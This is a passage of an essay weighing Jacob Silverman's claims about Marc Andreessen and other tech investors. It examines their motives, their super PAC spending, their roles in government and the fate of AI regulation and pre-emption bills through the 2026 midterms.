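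Plenty of people hold Andreessen's views without running a venture fund. The policy writer who wrote *The Conservative Futurist* says in Faster, Please!'s *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he has yet to find a word of the manifesto he disagrees with. The technology analyst who interviewed Andreessen for Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* also generally agrees with him on AI. Money may better explain why Andreessen's version reached so many readers than why anyone believes it.

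People with large stakes in AI also disagree with one another. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic support an industry-backed AI regulator modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, while Sacks opposes it, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026). Roger McNamee, who invested in Google and Facebook, rejects both the optimists and the doomers. In *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* (2026), he argues that rogue AI won't kill us and that the real danger is a financial bubble. Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla, both early backers of OpenAI, supported Kamala Harris in 2024, while Andreessen supported Trump.

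A defender of Silverman can explain some of this by looking more closely at the investments. The head of a leading laboratory may gain from rules that would hurt a start-up investor. In March 2024, Khosla argued publicly with Andreessen over whether companies should release powerful models for anyone to copy, which Khosla compared to open-sourcing the Manhattan Project. Khosla had invested in OpenAI, which kept its best models private, while Andreessen's firm had recently backed Mistral, which had given models away. Their financial interests predict that disagreement quite well. They predict the two men's choice of president much less well, although Andreessen's larger bet on crypto may account for part of it. And if interest can explain both support for a regulator and opposition to one, the theory will fit any outcome unless someone says in advance which investments lead to which view.

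Better evidence would come from cases where an investor's beliefs conflict with his financial interests. If Andreessen's firm owned a large part of a leading AI company and still fought a licensing law that would shut out that company's rivals, that would suggest conviction. So would an investor keeping the same views on AI regulation after selling all his AI shares. If his views changed within months of the sale, interest would be the better explanation. Andreessen's early published praise of Bitcoin doesn't help much to distinguish conviction from interest, because his firm had invested in Coinbase shortly before.

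Housing is one real case. In 2020 Andreessen complained that cities like San Francisco didn't build nearly enough of it. In 2022 the town of Atherton, California, where he had a home, considered allowing more multifamily housing, and The Atlantic reported that he and his wife wrote to object.

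## Whether the aim is freedom from regulation or control of government

The Atherton letter asked a town government to keep limiting what other people could build. Silverman makes a similar complaint about national politics, arguing that Andreessen's circle talks about free markets while seeking a government that works for it, and that some of its members have little patience with democracy. He told Krugman that some of these men have pursued two plans at once. One is to escape, for example through "seasteading", building floating communities beyond the reach of any state, which has so far come to nothing. The other is to "take over the government and do what we can".

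The manifesto recommends neither. Andreessen lists statism and authoritarianism among his enemies and says that technologically strong liberal democracies protect liberty and peace. His "patron saints" include many conventional free-market economists, but also Filippo Marinetti, who co-wrote the Italian Fascists' programme of 1919, and Nick Land, a philosopher who rejects democracy. Someone can admire Marinetti's views on machines without sharing his politics, so the list is weak evidence of Andreessen's own politics. Silverman relies more on what these men have said elsewhere and on what they have done.

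### Who has said what about democracy

Silverman's evidence is strongest on Thiel, who wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed "freedom and democracy are compatible". *Why Our Tech Overlords Took a Hard Right Turn*, The Bulwark's favourable review of *Gilded Rage*, quotes Silverman calling Thiel "tech's most influential authoritarian". Silverman also cites Musk's remark about wanting a Roman-style dictator, though he told Krugman that Musk might be trolling half the time.

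Silverman says much less about Andreessen. On the WhoWhatWhy podcast, he said that Andreessen talks about communists infiltrating the technology industry, thought its ordinary employees had moved too far left, and liked Trump's attacks on "woke" politics. Many people who believe in elections hold all three views.

Silverman comes closer to a charge against Andreessen in the book's account of Saudi money. According to The Bulwark, he describes how Andreessen, Horowitz and others welcomed Saudi investment, and writes that venture capitalists and their foreign backers "often shared a general disregard for democratic governance". In 2023 Horowitz said that "Saudi has a founder", whom one addresses as "his royal highness", which is high praise from a venture capitalist. The Bulwark's reviewer goes beyond this evidence in saying that these men "lust for a Saudi-like regime" in the United States,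 since taking a monarchy's money and flattering the monarch don't show that they want a monarchy at home.

Silverman sometimes generalises too. He told WhoWhatWhy that "all these guys" have an authoritarian streak, though a much stronger one in some than in others. In New Money Review's *The rise of techno-fascism* (2025), he says that when the top of the corporate world merges with the executive branch, "that's corporatism or fascism". Whether this applies to Andreessen depends on how far the two have merged and what part he has played.

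### From an endorsement to a seat on the council

Andreessen and Horowitz announced on their podcast in July 2024 that they would support Trump. They talked mostly about crypto, AI and Biden's proposed tax on unrealised gains. In October, after Kamala Harris replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, Horowitz told his staff that he would also give money to support her. He would have had little reason to support both candidates if he expected one party to take over the state for him.

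Silverman thinks the crypto industry showed the rest of Silicon Valley how to turn money into policy. It did this mainly through Fairshake, a super PAC, or US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Fairshake's three largest backers were Andreessen's firm and the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple. In the WhoWhatWhy transcript, Silverman says the industry gave Republicans over $200 billion. He must have meant million, since Fairshake and its affiliates raised roughly $200 million for the 2024 elections. They also supported Democrats as well as Republicans.

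About $40 million of it went toward defeating Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost, and White (2026) recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake boasted, "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". She thinks much of these committees' power in Congress comes from fear. If a senator believes one vote against crypto could bring $40 million in attack ads, the industry may never need to spend the money.

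Silverman told WhoWhatWhy that investors had set up a super PAC for AI on the same model. The super PAC, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with around $100 million and supports light regulation under a single set of national rules. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Several of the firm's people also went into government. Sriram Krishnan, a partner, became a senior White House adviser on AI. Scott Kupor, its former managing partner, took over the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for the federal workforce. Trump nominated Brian Quintenz, the firm's head of crypto policy, to lead the agency that regulates commodity trading, but withdrew the nomination in 2025 after the Winklevoss twins, who own a crypto exchange, lobbied against it. So the firm has influence,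 but other donors can outweigh it. Movement between industry and government is not new, and Silverman acknowledged to Krugman that there was a revolving door between the Obama administration and companies such as Uber and Amazon.

Defence fits Silverman's argument better. Andreessen Horowitz set aside $600 million for its "American Dynamism" investments in 2024 and about $1.2 billion in January 2026. Silverman told Krugman that these ideas are enticing to the industry and also bring in government contracts. Selling weapons to the state doesn't strictly contradict wanting a small one, because even a small state buys weapons, and buying them from start-ups gives the old contractors some competition. But an investor whose companies sell to the Pentagon needs the government to spend money on what they make as well as to leave him alone, so he has a reason to want friends inside it.

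### What the investors got on AI

Sacks had more direct influence on AI policy than Andreessen did. He was Trump's adviser, or "czar", on AI and crypto during the first year of the second term. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, says his programme was to move fast, remove regulatory barriers and treat China, rather than catastrophe, as the main threat. This is close to Andreessen's 2023 programme. Sacks also drew criticism for his own stakes in the industry, as Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reported.

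David Sacks left his post as AI and crypto czar on 26 March 2026. His appointment allowed only 130 days of service, which he hadn't served consecutively, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). Reuters reported that he became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, where he could make recommendations on a wider range of technology. Andreessen is a member of the council, which the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to Sacks, calls a "who's who" of Sacks's venture capitalist peers. The council can only advise, but Basu says Sacks still has direct access to the president.

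That access seems to have mattered in the spring. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough for it to consider reviewing new models before release. Sacks and industry leaders objected that the planned 90 days was too long for AI and would help China, and Trump weakened the plan. A White House spokesman told Axios that the president listens to many experts and that his "open line" to technology leaders has widened America's lead. In September, Sacks still said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that safety was up to developers and that the fears were "becoming a panic".

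The investors did worse on pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. They have a reasonable case for it, since fifty sets of state rules are harder for a start-up to follow than for Google, but that case depends on a federal rule replacing the state ones. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, with no comparable federal law to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Another attempt failed that December, and Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the laws stayed in force unless a judge struck them down.

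Supporters of pre-emption then began to offer something in exchange. In June 2026 the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed to override state laws for three years as part of a federal framework, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte's FRONTIER Act followed in July, offering uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk assessments to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

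The main proposals now are much further from what Andreessen wants. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, with evaluations of advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require approval before release. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. None of the three would override stronger state laws. In about a year and a half, the pre-emption period in the leading proposals fell from ten years to three, and then to none.

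It's hard to see how this could have happened if these investors controlled the government. Even the White House has changed course. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force, a body named for superintelligence, has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They also say that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. Sacks argued for nearly the opposite in the spring.

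But none of the three bills has become law. SAFE is the only one with a Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The United States still has no general law on frontier AI, so an industry that wants Congress to do nothing is getting what it wants for now.

### The elections of 2026

Crypto and AI super PACs spent about $250 million in the midterm congressional elections. Fairshake's spokesman claimed a success rate of roughly 92%. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates. In Ohio, the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

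The AI committees spent $79 million across 68 seats and had similar trouble. The most they spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan reports that her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centres helped the Democrats win Congress. The committees had expected some of this, and Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes them changing tactics in response to opposition from both parties.

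Win rates are a poor measure of the money's effect. A committee can raise its rate by backing safe incumbents or lower it by helping allies who are already in trouble. 2026 was also a bad year for Republicans, regardless of who funded their advertisements. By White's figures, crypto did better in the primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million it spent on competitive contests backed winners.

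The most expensive fight over AI was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on AI safety. Bores came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The money may therefore have helped to remove an opponent without replacing him with someone friendlier, though it might still deter other legislators from writing such laws.

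Bores also had about $15 million in support from Public First, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent. Public First is a network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Companies that favour regulation also try to write it. In October Politico published a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

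A contest between two sets of rich donors makes it harder to describe AI politics as a single class taking over the state. It doesn't answer Silverman's complaint about money, because most people still can't enter that contest.

### Lobbying or something worse

Andreessen and Horowitz describe their politics as self-defence. In *The Little Tech Agenda* they argue that large companies can defend their own interests in Washington, while start-ups have nobody to represent them. Horowitz wrote in December 2023 that the firm would support candidates of either party who favoured technology and oppose those who didn't. Andreessen also says that Biden officials told him in 2024 not to bother funding AI start-ups, because the government meant to let only a few large companies build the technology. If so, he had good reason to fight back, but this is his own account of private meetings, and no such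 policy ever appeared. A firm that can raise $15 billion is also an odd representative for small companies, though the companies it invests in are often small.

Silverman offers two descriptions of what the investors are doing, and they don't fit together very well. One is that the politics of part of the industry now resemble those of tobacco or big oil. The comparison holds even in detail, since the 1965 law in which Congress required a health warning on cigarette packets also stopped the states from requiring stronger ones. Explaining why an industry would want such a law doesn't require a theory of authoritarianism.

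Silverman also describes men who think they have a right to rule. He told Krugman that some of them see themselves as a genetic or cognitive elite, and that they blame the public and the government for a future that hasn't arrived. The Bulwark quotes him as saying that they pursue "power for its own sake".

Reviewers have mostly liked the book, which Publishers Weekly calls "incisive". Walker praises it but notes that Silverman writes from the left, and asks why Silicon Valley should be expected to hold liberal values. Walker sees a "politically incoherent coalition" in which many of the billionaires seem to have backed Trump out of fear or greed rather than ideology. He points out that the alliance between Musk and Trump lasted only six months. Backers driven by fear or greed can do a lot of damage, but unlike committed authoritarians, they are likely to change sides when their interests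 change.

The two aims differ in how people behave when they lose. A lobby that loses an election raises more money for the next one, while people with an authoritarian project try to make losing irrelevant by ignoring courts, refusing to accept results or using prosecutors against their opponents. So far the midterms look like lobbying. The committees spent a fortune, lost most of the races that got the most money, and published a flattering statistic. Hashim and colleagues expect AI money in the 2028 election to far exceed the midterm total. Silverman had allowed for this, telling WhoWhatWhy that something had changed even if the 2026 and 2028 elections were normal.

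Trump's order against state AI laws is a harder case, because it came after Congress had refused to block those laws. But the order sent the dispute to the courts, and presidents of both parties have used orders in this way. It would be much more alarming if, with Andreessen's or Sacks's support, the administration punished an AI company for warning about its own technology or kept enforcing the order after losing in court.

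The best evidence for Silverman's darker description comes from crypto. Trump entered the crypto business during the 2024 campaign. In October 2025 he pardoned Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the exchange Binance, who had pleaded guilty to failing to prevent money laundering. Silverman told Krugman that Zhao was already in business with the Trump family, and he describes the family's company as a "drop box" for people who want to give the president money. If he is right, this is a kind of corruption that tobacco companies never achieved. But this evidence concerns Trump and Zhao. Silverman's evidence about Andreessen consists of an endorsement, large donations, former colleagues in office and a seat on an advisory council, all of which are familiar forms of influence in the oil industry.
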